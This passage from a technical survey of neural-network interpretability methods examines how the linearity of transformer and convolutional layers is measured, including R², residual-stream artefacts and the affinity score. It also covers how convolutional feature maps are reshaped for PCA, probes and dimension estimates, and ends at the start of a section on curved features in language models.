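The analyst runs many inputs through the network and stores each vector x that enters the layer and each vector y that leaves it. The best affine map Ax + b is the one with the smallest total squared error, and it has an exact formula:

A = Cov(y, x) Cov(x)⁻¹ and b = mean(y) − A · mean(x).

The usual score is the share of the output variance that this map explains,

R² = 1 − Σ ‖y − Ax − b‖² / Σ ‖y − mean(y)‖².

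An affine layer scores 1, and a map that does no better than always predicting the mean scores 0.

The score should be computed on inputs that were not used to fit the map. If the inputs have more entries than there are examples, a linear map can usually reproduce any outputs exactly. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) reports almost perfectly linear layers in two models that process both text and images. The sample had 1,563 text tokens, each with 4,096 entries, and the paper describes no held-out set, so a linear map could have scored perfectly on the text tokens whatever the layers computed. The larger sample of 21,964 image tokens reduces this problem, but a linear map fitted to unrelated outputs would still be expected to explain about 4,096/21,964, or 19%, of the variance.

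In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) used an early version of the recipe. They trained a linear layer to imitate each component of BERT and scored it by γ, the average cosine similarity between its outputs and the real ones. Because γ can easily be high if all the real outputs point in similar directions, they measured the average cosine c between randomly chosen tokens and rescaled the score to (γ − c)/(1 − c). For example, a raw score of 0.8 with c = 0.6 becomes 0.5.

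The MLPs' corrected scores fell over the first three layers, stayed level until about the tenth, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the MLPs with their linear approximations, starting from the last layer, and fine-tuned the resulting model. Accuracy was about the same as when they deleted the MLPs, so the linear part of an MLP's computation seems to have contributed very little to accuracy on their task.

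A linear map's fit to attention needs more cautious interpretation, because attention mixes in information from other tokens. A map that receives only one token's vector cannot reproduce that information, even if attention combines the tokens linearly. A poor fit to attention, or to a whole transformer layer, can therefore mean that the map lacked some of the inputs.

### Why whole transformer layers score 0.99

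Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, applied the recipe to whole layers of language models, including models from the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families. They put the residual stream before a layer in a matrix X and the stream after it in a matrix Y, with one row per token. They then centred both and divided each by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their linearity score is

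1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖², over all matrices A,

where X̃ and Ỹ are the rescaled matrices. Dividing Y by its size makes its total variance 1, and A can undo any scaling of X, so the score is simply R² on the data used for the fit. It was close to 1 in every model they tested, and they give 0.99 as the headline figure.

Since each layer only adds a vector f(x) to the residual stream, the stream after it is

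y = x + f(x).

The identity map predicts that y equals x, so its error is f(x). If f(x) is one tenth the size of y, with both centred, the squared error is one hundredth of the total and the identity map scores 0.99. The best linear map scores at least as high. This is true however nonlinear f is, and even if its outputs are random.

The exact relation is just as simple. The best linear prediction of x + f(x) is x plus the best linear prediction of f(x), so both fits leave the same errors. Therefore,

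1 − score = (1 − R²_f) · ‖F‖² / ‖Y‖²,

where R²_f is the share of the variance of f(x) that a linear map explains, and F is the centred matrix of the vectors f(x). With a size ratio of one tenth, a layer whose contribution is half predictable scores 0.995, and one whose contribution is completely unpredictable scores 0.99.

Razzhigaev and colleagues recognise the problem. They found that each layer's contribution was small compared with the stream, and that the score dropped considerably when they subtracted the layer's input from its output. The 0.99 score is therefore mainly evidence that a single layer changes the stream very little. That small change also helps explain why they could remove some of the highest-scoring layers without much harm.

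To remove the residual stream, Mussabayev and Mussabayev rescale both layers to size 1, subtract one from the other, and use the difference as the target without rescaling it again. Under their formula, a matrix of zeros scores 1 − ‖Ỹ − X̃‖², which is close to 1 whenever neighbouring layers are similar. The high scores they report without the residual stream could therefore be an artefact of this similarity.

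Another safeguard is to report the identity map's score next to the fitted map's. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi et al., 2023) does this for every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, using 3,000 held-out sentences. The fitted map explained more variance than the identity throughout both models, and in BERT the identity failed completely between most layers. The paper also uses each map to skip from a given layer to the last and read off GPT-2's next token. From every layer up to the 44th, the fitted map matched the full model's top prediction over 20 percentage points more often than the identity did. A linear map can therefore capture real changes to the residual stream.

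### Changes during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the average score fell gradually during pretraining in every model they examined that had public checkpoints. When they fine-tuned seven models on three language-understanding tasks and on predicting human preferences, the score rose in every case, by between 0.004 and 0.38. They conclude that pretraining makes layers less linear and that fine-tuning partly reverses this.

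The pretraining scores behind this conclusion include the residual stream, so they can fall just because the layers start to add larger vectors. If R²_f stayed at 0.5 while the size ratio grew from 0.1 to 0.2, the score would fall from 0.995 to 0.98, although the layers' contributions were no less linear than before. The fine-tuning scores don't have this weakness because they leave out the residual stream.

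In another experiment, the researchers pretrained small models with a penalty on the angle between the residual streams at neighbouring layers. This lowered the linearity scores measured without the residual stream, though one might expect it to raise them. The researchers suggest that the layers compensated for having to make smaller changes by making more nonlinear ones. The larger model, with 650 million parameters, improved from 43.3 to 46.1 on the SuperGLUE collection of language tasks.

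An average over tokens can also hide a few large errors. In OPT-1.3B, some layers had a long tail of tokens on which the linear fit was poor. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) therefore computed the error for each token and compared it with how well a second model could reconstruct the preceding text from that token's activations. Tokens that carried more of the preceding text, typically articles and punctuation marks, tended to have smaller errors. The correlation ranged from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2 9B. This error again includes the residual stream and isn't divided by the size of the layer's contribution, so the smaller errors may only mean that these tokens' activations change less from layer to layer.

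### Linear recoverability of feed-forward blocks

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fits a linear map to only the MLP, which the paper calls the feed-forward block. This avoids both the residual stream and the missing context, because the map predicts the block's output before the model adds it to the stream, and the block processes each token separately. Whipp calls the held-out R² of the exact least-squares fit the block's linear recoverability. The study tests three small language models, each with 12 blocks and vectors of 768 entries, on about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per block, a fifth of them held out.

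| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These values are far from a uniform 0.99, and they follow no common trend with depth. The profiles barely changed when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles, and profiles from different texts had correlations of at least 0.95. Individual values are less certain. For example, GPT-2's block 10 scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 on average in a five-fold cross-validation.

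The low values for GPT-2 are also hard to reconcile with Salfati's finding that linear maps explained about 95% of the variance at every reported depth of that model. Salfati fitted linear maps to whole blocks, including attention, so the two studies measured different things. A few outputs with very large variance can also dominate either study's result.

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function, GELU, but their profiles differ sharply. Whipp concludes that linear recoverability is learned, not architectural. The comparison rules out the activation function as the sole explanation, but the two architectures differ in other ways. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* also found that Pythia's MLPs were harder to replace with linear maps than GPT-2's, and suggests that the cause is Pythia's parallel attention and MLP, together with its different position encoding. Training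 one architecture several times from different random weights would separate the effects of learning from those of architecture.

### What a high or low R² can hide

R² weights each output by its variance. Suppose a block has 100 outputs, one with a variance of 9,900 and the rest with a variance of 1. A map that predicts the first output perfectly and the others not at all has an R² of 0.99. Similarly, GPT-2's block 2, the most linear in the survey, had an overall R² of 0.996, but the median R² of its individual outputs was only 0.16. Pythia's block 0 had a lower overall R², 0.92, but a median of 0.89.

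Whipp measured the same difference by restricting the rank of the linear map. A rank-1 map was enough to reach 90% of the full R² in GPT-2's block 2, while Pythia's block 0 needed rank 376. A report of per-layer R² should therefore include the median over outputs, which takes almost no extra work.

In the survey, Whipp also tested whether simple products of inputs account for what the linear map missed. Whipp kept the best linear map fixed and added a rank-16 bilinear term, which multiplies pairs of linear readouts. Across the 36 blocks, the median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain was uncorrelated with the amount of variance left to explain.

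Whipp's result rules out a small number of products as an explanation for the remainder, but a larger number could still account for it. A full quadratic function of 768 inputs has 295,296 different product terms, and each block of llama-160m multiplies 3,072 pairs of signals by design, so sixteen products could capture only a small part of either. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived the best quadratic approximation directly from a network's weights and report that it explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of the networks they studied.

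Even a good linear fit may not describe how a layer responds to small changes in its input. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y = x³, the best linear fit has a slope of 0.6, but the average slope of the curve is 1. The two slopes always agree when the input has a Gaussian distribution. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compared the fitted matrix with the average derivative for what a transformer layer adds to the residual stream. Their cosine similarity was 0.44 on real activations and 0.98 on artificial Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance. An analyst who wants to know how sensitive a layer is should therefore compute its derivatives rather than rely on the fitted matrix.

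### Ill-conditioned fits

A poor fit can also come from the fitting method rather than from nonlinearity in the network. When Whipp trained a linear layer by gradient descent to imitate GPT-2's block 1, it reached an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps. The exact formula gave 0.95 on the same block, which is one of the most linear in the model.

The cause is that the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. In plain gradient descent, the share of the error that remains along a direction with variance λ after t steps is

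(1 − ηλ)ᵗ,

where η is the step size. If η is more than 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest variance, the fit diverges. With η = 1/λ_max, a direction with one ten-thousandth of the largest variance still has 74% of its error after 3,000 steps. For GPT-2's block 1, the ratio between the largest and smallest variance was about 30 million. Whipp estimates that the linear layer would have needed around 50,000 steps.

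Zhao and colleagues trained their linear imitations of BERT's components for three passes through the data, so their scores may be too low for the same reason. Solving for the linear map exactly avoids this problem but requires inverting a nearly singular matrix. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* stabilises the inversion with ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large weights.

### Replacing blocks with their linear fits

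To find out whether the unexplained part matters, researchers put the linear map into the network and measure how much worse its predictions become. Whipp's results show that R² is a poor guide to this:

| Block replaced | Held-out R² | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
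| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

Replacing the first block of llama-160m with the linear map nearly tripled the model's perplexity, from about 41 to about 117, although the map missed only 4% of the variance. Adding the bilinear term raised that block's R² by just 0.002 but cut the increase in perplexity from 76 to 43. Later layers evidently depend on directions that contribute very little to the variance.

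A small increase in perplexity is also ambiguous. It may mean that the MLP is close to linear, or only that the MLP adds little to the residual stream, as *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* acknowledges. That paper replaced single MLPs with linear maps in six models. No replacement in GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by more than 3.7%, while replacing the first MLP of Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%. Deleting the block is the natural control, and in BERT, Zhao and colleagues found that deletion did about as well as linear replacement.

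Fine-tuning after the replacement makes the comparison harder still. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* linearised four MLPs of GPT-2 Medium and fine-tuned the model, which lowered perplexity to 10.2% below the original. Fine-tuning an unmodified copy lowered it by 14.8%, and the linearised model reached only 13.5% with further training. The paper concludes that the nonlinearity in these layers was harmful, but removing it for every token gave no benefit over fine-tuning alone. Some tokens may still be better off without it, because a version that applied either the linear map or the original MLP to each token lowered perplexity by 17.3%.

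### The affinity score

*From Alexnet to Transformers* (Bouniot, Redko and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) measures only the activation functions. Its method uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution of points into another while keeping the average squared distance moved as small as possible. The square root of that minimum average is the Wasserstein distance W₂.

Let X be the inputs to an activation function and Y its outputs, with means μ and covariance matrices Σ. The first step is to find the affine map T(x) = Ax + b that gives the inputs the same mean and covariance as the outputs, using

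A = Σ_Y^½ (Σ_Y^½ Σ_X Σ_Y^½)^(−½) Σ_Y^½ and b = μ_Y − Aμ_X.

For a single unit, A is just the standard deviation of the output divided by that of the input. The affinity score then compares the transformed inputs with the real outputs:

ρ = 1 − W₂(T(X), Y) / √(2 tr Σ_Y),

where tr Σ_Y is the total variance of the outputs. The denominator is the typical distance between points of T(X) and Y paired at random, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If the activation function is linear on its inputs, as ReLU is when they are all positive, the score is 1. The list of scores for all the activation functions in a network is its non-linearity signature.

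Bouniot and colleagues computed signatures for image classifiers from the decade after 2012, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In AlexNet and the VGG networks, the scores varied little between layers. In GoogLeNet they ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, and later convolutional networks had more and more activations that were nearly linear. In 2020, vision transformers reversed this trend, with the lowest scores of all. Swin transformers and ConvNeXt, which combine ideas from transformers and convolutional networks, had signatures closer to those of AlexNet and VGG. The score covers only activation functions, so it doesn't measure how nonlinear the attention in these transformers is.

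Residual connections also had a clear effect here. Of two 20-layer networks, one trained with residual connections and one without, only the first had a separate group of activation functions with scores close to 1. These were the ReLUs directly after the addition. Their inputs include the output of an earlier ReLU, which is never negative, so they probably have few negative values to remove.

The paper also reports that in most families of networks, some statistic of the signature, such as its median or spread, predicted accuracy better than depth or size did. But the researchers chose the best statistic separately for each family, and each family has only a handful of models, so some of these relationships could be due to chance.

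### Is the affinity score better than R²?

Bouniot and colleagues give three reasons for not using R². They argue that regression yields only the best linear estimator, while their map is an optimal way of aligning the two distributions. R² also has no lower limit, while their score stays between 0 and 1. Finally, they found no consistent relationship between the two measures. The correlation was 0.85 in DenseNets and −0.48 in ResNets, and averaged 0.14 across eight network families.

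The first reason is weak because their map is also affine, and the regression by definition predicts the outputs with the smallest squared error of any affine map. The second applies only when R² is computed on held-out data or the regression has no constant term, since otherwise R² cannot fall below 0. The third shows that the measures differ, but not which is right.

A more serious difference is that R² compares each prediction with the output for the same input, while the affinity score compares only the two distributions. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a layer computes y = 2|x| − 1. This folds the interval in half and stretches it back, so y is also spread evenly between −1 and 1. The affine map is the identity, the Wasserstein distance is 0 and the affinity score is a perfect 1. But y is uncorrelated with x, so R² is 0. Any nonlinear map that preserves the distribution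 would also have an affinity score of 1.

For a single unit whose activation function never decreases, this problem disappears. In one dimension, the cheapest way to match two sets of numbers is to sort both and pair them in order. An increasing function keeps its inputs in order, and so does the affine map, so the cheapest pairing matches every input with its own output. If r is the correlation between the unit's input and output, the squared distance is 2σ²(1 − r), where σ² is the variance of the output, and the score becomes

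ρ = 1 − √(1 − r).

For a single unit, R² = r², so R² and the affinity score determine each other. The two measures would rank any set of such units in the same order. For a ReLU whose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, R² is 0.80 and the affinity score is 0.68.

The match is less exact in practice. GELU, which vision transformers use, decreases slightly for inputs below about −0.75, but its output there stays between −0.17 and 0, so wrong pairings can change the score only slightly. In a layer of many units with correlated inputs, the pairing with the smallest total distance may not be the true one, even if every activation function is increasing. Bouniot and colleagues also average each convolutional channel over the image before computing the score, and the averaged output is not a function of the averaged input. Wrong pairings can only reduce the distance, which makes a layer look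 more linear. The score is therefore reasonable for activation functions but unsuitable for whole blocks, which can rearrange their inputs freely.

### Nearly linear layers in a nonlinear stack

Layers that are each nearly affine can combine into a map that is far from affine, even though composing exactly affine maps always gives an affine map. Suppose the data fill a flat disc of radius 1 evenly, and each layer rotates every point around the centre by 3.6° times the square of its distance from the centre, so points nearer the rim turn further. The best linear map from the input explains 99.98% of the variance in the output of one layer, 98% after 10 layers, 57% after 50, and 10% after 100, when the rim has turned through a full circle.

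The errors build up quickly because every layer deviates from linearity in the same way. As long as the unexplained share is small, it grows with the square of the number of layers. The affinity score would not detect this deviation, because each layer maps the disc onto itself and so the whole stack would score 1.

Bartlett, Evans and Long (2018) prove in *Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* that a broad class of smooth, invertible maps on a bounded region can be written exactly as a sequence of m maps, for any number m, each equal to the identity plus a slowly varying function. The original map must not mirror the space, and its inverse must never stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. The rate at which the added function can vary shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, so with enough layers, each layer can be as close to the identity as one likes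 while the network as a whole remains strongly nonlinear.

Experiments on language models are consistent with this. In GPT-2 Medium, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* found that replacing any one of the twelve MLPs from layer 4 to layer 15 raised perplexity by no more than about 2.5%. Replacing all twelve at once raised it by 246%, whereas compounding the individual increases would give at most about a third. As in Salfati's experiment, part of this excess comes from distorted inputs, so it doesn't directly measure how nonlinear the twelve layers are together.

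Fitting a single linear map across several layers avoids that problem. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, predicted the residual stream of one language model from the stream k layers earlier. They scored the predictions separately for many features, which are directions that another method had found in the stream. Between neighbouring layers, the map predicted a large number of these features with an R² above 0.95, although the residual stream accounts for part of this success. The fit usually worsened as k grew. They estimated that about 2,200 directions reached layer 10 linearly from the layer before it, but only about 1,300 from ten layers back. For layer 21, however, the fit was worst at a distance of ten layers and improved beyond that, which they leave unexplained.

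## Handling convolutional feature maps

Factorisation, PCA, probes and linear fits all start from a matrix with one row per example, but a convolutional layer outputs a four-way array. The layer slides the same weights over its input, so each channel produces a feature map, a grid with one activation per position. VGG-16's last pooling layer has 512 channels and a 7×7 grid, which gives about 1.25 million numbers for 50 images. An analyst can turn this array into a matrix in several ways, and the choice can change a measured rank from 49 to 1.

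### Three ways to build the matrix

Flattening puts all 25,088 of an image's activations in one row. Treating positions as rows gives each of the image's 49 positions its own row of 512 activations. Averaging replaces each feature map with its mean, which leaves 512 numbers per image.

| Choice | Matrix | Largest possible rank | Weights in a 1,000-class probe | Memory for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
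| Flatten | 50 × 25,088 | 50 | 25,089,000 | 100 MB |
| Positions as rows | 2,450 × 512 | 512 | 513,000 | 2 MB |
| Average over positions | 50 × 512 | 50 | 513,000 | 2 MB |

The weights include one constant per class, and the memory figures assume four bytes per weight. With 50 rows, PCA can return at most 49 components after centring, however many directions the layer uses. A linear probe can also fit any labelling of the 50 images if their rows are linearly independent.

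Two small examples show how the choices differ. In the first, a single channel detects an object that appears at a different position in each of 49 images. In the second, the grid has two positions, and in every image only channel 1 is active on the left and only channel 2 is active on the right.

| Example | Rank, flattened | Rank, positions as rows | Rank, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, 49 places | 49 | 1 | 1 |
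| Same layout in every image | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Flattening a feature map treats the same channel at two positions as two unrelated features, so moving an object adds directions along which the representation varies. Flattening also ignores which positions are next to each other, so scrambling the positions in every image's feature map in the same way would leave the PCA spectrum and all the distances unchanged.

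Treating positions as rows assumes that a channel has the same meaning everywhere, and it discards each row's location and source image. The covariance matrix of these rows is the sum of the covariance of the image averages and the average covariance within an image. A high linear dimension can therefore mean that the images differ or that each image contains many different things. Subtracting each image's average from its rows isolates the within-image covariance.

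### What averaging removes

A flattened probe gives a class the score

s = Σ wₚ·xₚ + b, summed over the positions p,

where xₚ is the vector of channel activations at position p and wₚ holds the weights for that position. A probe on the averages computes w·(Σ xₚ / 49) + b, which is the same formula with every wₚ equal to w/49. Averaging is therefore equivalent to a flattened probe with weights tied across positions. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) describes the same weight sharing in networks that average their feature maps before the final layer.

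Suppose a feature map has one channel and two positions, with activations (1, 0) for an object on the left and (0, 1) for one on the right. The activations average ½ in both cases, so no probe on the averages can separate the two images. A probe on the flattened activations with weights 1 and −1 gives scores of 1 and −1.

A linear probe gives the same scores whether the analyst averages the activations across positions before applying it or applies it at each position and then averages the scores. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) uses this equivalence to replace a network's averaging and final linear layer with a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same weights at every position. The equivalence fails if the analyst applies softmax at each position before averaging, because softmax is nonlinear.

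Averaging removes the location of activity within a channel, but a network can still encode location by using different channels for different places. If one channel responds only on the left and another only on the right, activity on the left gives averages of (½, 0) and activity on the right gives (0, ½), which a linear probe separates easily. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that networks can learn such a code. They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to name the cell from its averaged feature maps. The network was 100% accurate even on a 7×7 grid, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. When they trained a version that randomly shuffled the channels after averaging, accuracy fell to 21–24%.

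These networks learned the location task directly, but Islam and colleagues report that averaged features from networks trained for other tasks also contain position information. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) identifies zero padding, the border of zeros that many networks add around each feature map, as a key source of this information. Zero padding cannot be the only source, since Islam and colleagues' networks were just as accurate with borders that repeated or mirrored the image. A successful probe on averaged features therefore does not show that the probed property is independent of position.

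Max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each feature map, also reduces the map to one number but adds a nonlinearity of its own. For two activations a and b,

max(a, b) = a + max(b − a, 0),

which contains a ReLU. If a and b are each 0 or 1, twice their maximum minus twice their average is 1 when exactly one of them is on. A linear probe that receives both the maximum and the average can thus compute XOR across two positions, which no linear probe on the flattened layer can do. Max pooling is harmless when the network itself applies it at that point, but if the analyst adds it, the probe is no longer a linear probe of the layer.

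### Testing whether a convolutional layer is linear

The factorisation method can treat positions as rows because a convolution with 3×3 filters multiplies each 3×3 patch of its input by the same weight matrix W. If X has one row per patch, the output is A = max(XW, 0), as in a fully connected layer. If all the rows of A have the same on/off pattern, a convolution without a ReLU could replace the layer on that batch.

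Treating each position as a separate row can make a linear layer look nonlinear when its images share a layout, such as sky above and grass below. In the example with the same layout in every image, the rows of the support matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the rectangle cover number is 2. If each image is flattened into a single row instead, every row is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the cover number is 1. One matrix acting on the whole image could replace the layer, because each position has the same units switched off in every image.

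When each row is a spatial position, the simplest linear fit from one layer to the next predicts the output at a position from the input at the same position. A 3×3 convolution also uses the eight surrounding positions, so this regression can fit poorly even if the layer has no nonlinearity. A single-token fit to attention can fail for the same reason.

Giving the regression the whole 3×3 patch solves the problem. With 512 channels, the regression then has 4,608 inputs and about 2.4 million coefficients, and the same coefficients apply at every position. A regression between two flattened layers of this size would have 629 million coefficients, and fitting it without regularisation would take more than 25,088 images.

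### Why positions are not independent samples

Treating each position as a row turns 50 images into 2,450 rows, but the rows are not independent samples. Each position in VGG-16's last pooling layer depends on a window of the input image 212 pixels wide. Neighbouring windows are offset by 32 pixels, so away from the image borders they overlap by 85%. The activations can differ more than this figure suggests, because pixels near the centre of a window usually matter more than those at its edge, but many neighbouring rows will still be similar.

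Near-duplicates can make the TwoNN estimate too low or too high. Suppose every point's two nearest neighbours in other images are at distances 1.00 and 1.05, which gives an estimate of about 20. If each point also has one near-duplicate in its own image at distance 0.2, the ratio of the two nearest distances becomes 5 and the estimate drops to 0.6. If each point instead has two near-duplicates, one on each side at almost equal distances, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate can become very large, as it did for evenly spaced points on a helix.

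The likelihood behind TwoNN strictly requires that no two points share neighbours. Ansuini and colleagues note that ignoring this requirement makes little difference in practice, but their data points were whole images, so their result may not hold for positions within an image. It is safer to exclude rows from the same image when searching for neighbours, or to keep one random position per image.

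Dependence between positions in the same image also affects probes and linear fits. If an analyst puts a random 80% of the rows in the training set, a position with four neighbours on the grid has a 99.8% chance of having at least one of them in that set. All the positions from one image should therefore go into the same set, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with all the states from one question.

These warnings about dimension estimates and probes follow from how the methods work, but no published experiment seems to have measured how large either effect is on feature maps.

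### What published studies chose

Collins and colleagues treated each position as a row, then reshaped the compressed matrix back into feature maps so that the rest of the network could run. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 channels in its first layers and 512 in its last, while the grid shrinks from 32×32 to 4×4. A batch of 50 images gives a matrix of 51,200 × 64 near the input and 800 × 512 near the output. NMF with 64 components can reproduce the early layers exactly, whatever the activations are, but the last layers may need up to 512. This complicates comparisons between early and late layers, but does not affect their comparisons between networks at the same layer.

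Flattening a feature map can make a probe too large to fit in memory. The first few layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million features each. Alain and Bengio report that a single probe on such a layer can take several gigabytes, more than all the network's weights. They gave each Inception probe a fixed random subset of 1,000 features, which was a quarter of the features at one point in the network but only 0.2% of the 426,320 features at another. They acknowledge finding no simple "fair" solution, although 13 of the 17 probes had more than 100,000 features to draw from.

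For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the image, which reduced the first block from 200,704 features to 256. They call this step "2D pooling" and do not say whether they took the average or the maximum. For the other network they used a random subset of features, which keeps some information about location within each channel. Pooling discards that information, so the probe errors for the two networks are not directly comparable. Alain and Bengio also considered learning a projection to fewer features, but this has the same memory problem, because reducing 426,320 features to 1,000 takes 426 million weights, as many as a 1,000-class probe on all the features.

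Intrinsic dimension takes much less computation on flattened data, because TwoNN needs only the distances between images. Ansuini and colleagues flattened pooling layers with up to 802,816 activations per image. On artificial data placed in a 100,000-dimensional space, they found that the number of coordinates did not significantly reduce accuracy. PCA is also feasible. The covariance matrix of 802,816 units would take up about 2.6 terabytes, but for 500 images the analyst can get the same nonzero eigenvalues from a 500×500 matrix of dot products between the images' centred activation vectors.

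In their comparison of architectures, the last hidden layer was fully connected in AlexNet and the VGG networks but was an average over positions in the ResNets. Averaging removes some of the variation caused by moving an object, so it may have contributed to the ResNets' lower dimensions. Averaging cannot explain the strong correlation between dimension and error within the ResNet family, because every ResNet uses it.

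Bouniot and colleagues averaged feature maps over positions before computing their affinity score. After averaging, equal inputs to a ReLU can have different outputs. For example, activations of (3, −3) and (0, 0) at two positions both average to 0 before the ReLU, but to 1.5 and 0 after it. Averaging could also inflate the score, because averages of many values tend towards a normal distribution, and an affine map can turn any normal distribution into any other of the same dimension. Bouniot and colleagues report that flattening the feature maps instead gave the same scores, which suggests that neither problem was serious in the case they tested. When a batch had fewer images than channels, they stabilised the covariance estimate with shrinkage, which pulls it towards a simpler matrix.

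### Lessons from similarity measures

The most explicit discussions of reshaping come from research on comparing representations. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that finds the most strongly correlated linear combinations of units in two layers. To compare the same layer in two networks, or at two stages of training, it treats each position as a row, because each position receives the same image patch in both. To compare different layers, which lack this correspondence, it flattens the feature maps.

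They also found a way to reduce the computation that flattening requires. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image and the network wraps around at the image borders, a Fourier transform of each feature map splits the covariance matrix into separate blocks, one per spatial frequency. For 512 channels on a 7×7 grid, this replaces one matrix of 629 million entries with 49 blocks that have 12.8 million in total. Most networks pad with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the result is only approximate for them.

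*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) compared the two reshapings. Its measure rotates one representation to match another as closely as possible and reports the remaining distance. With flattened data, the rotation can mix positions as well as channels, so the measure treated images with scrambled positions as equivalent to the originals. The measure detected the scrambling when positions were rows, because the rotation could then mix only channels. Flattening also required more data. The distance was still rising at 10,000 images with flattened data, but leveled off sooner with positions as rows.

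Some later studies use different reshapings for different measures. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) flattens the activations for one measure and treats positions as rows for two others. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, averages the feature maps down to a 7×7 grid and then flattens them. Some measures need more rows than columns or become too slow on flattened data, so for these *ReSi* treats positions as rows and keeps every 49th one. The paper calls this resampling "suboptimal". If the rows are ordered image by image, every 49th row comes from the same position in each image, so picking a random position in each image would give a better sample.

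### Tokens and image patches

Transformers present the same choice, with tokens in place of positions. A vision transformer that cuts a 224×224 image into 32×32-pixel patches has a 7×7 grid of patch tokens. Many vision transformers also add a special token whose final state feeds the classifier. *ReSi* uses only this token for vision transformers. For language models, it uses a special token, the average over all tokens, or the last token.

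Texts also differ in length, so flattening requires cutting or padding them to the same number of tokens. If every token is a row, longer texts count for more. In a batch with one text of 10 tokens and another of 990, 99% of the rows come from the second. *ReSi* gives this bias as one reason not to compare all tokens. Sampling the same number of tokens from each text removes the imbalance, but tokens from the same text are still dependent, even when they are far apart, because attention can link distant tokens. All tokens from a text should therefore go into the same set, either training or test.

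### Reporting more than one reshaping

The main analysis should use the reshaping that matches the next operation in the network. VGG-16 feeds the output of its last pooling layer into a fully connected layer, which can use different weights at every position, so a probe on the flattened features is appropriate there. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over positions, so a probe on the averages has the same input as the classifier. Between two convolutional layers, it is natural to treat each position as a row and to give any linear fit the whole patch that the convolution uses at that position.

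The analyst should then repeat the measurement with at least one other reshaping, and report the number of images, the grid size, the number of channels and the largest possible rank each time. For probes, the analyst can compare the 512 averages with a random subset of 512 flattened features, so that both inputs are the same size. If a probe on all the flattened features is more accurate than one on the averages, the analyst can test whether location is the reason by shuffling the positions separately within each image. Shuffling destroys the layout but leaves the averages and the number of features unchanged, so an advantage that depends on location should disappear.

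When positions are the rows, the analyst should repeat the measurement with one random position per image, over several draws, and compare the results with those from a random sample of the same number of rows taken from all positions. If the two disagree, dependence within images is affecting the result. The analyst should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole images. Resampling the 2,450 rows as if they were independent could make the intervals up to seven times too narrow, because there are 49 rows per image and interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

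## Curved features in language models

Researchers have isolated individual features in language models and examined their shape, because a score for a whole layer, such as its intrinsic dimension or the R² of a linear fit, doesn't show which features are curved. They disagree about what the results mean for the linear representation hypothesis, partly because it has a strong and a weak form.

### The strong and weak forms

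Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some of the features they use as directions in activation space, from a strong form, that they represent all of them this way. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form "much more speculative", because finding many linear features does not show that the others are linear too.

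The survey by Lee and colleagues catalogues the evidence. Linear probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2 and Pythia. Sparse autoencoders learn a long list of directions (the dictionary) and approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. One such direction in Claude 3 Sonnet represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. Other studies compare word pairs such as "king" and "queen". In Llama 2 7B, pairs that differed in gender shared a direction, as did pairs that differed in language and pairs that differed in plurality, but pairs that named a part and its whole did not.

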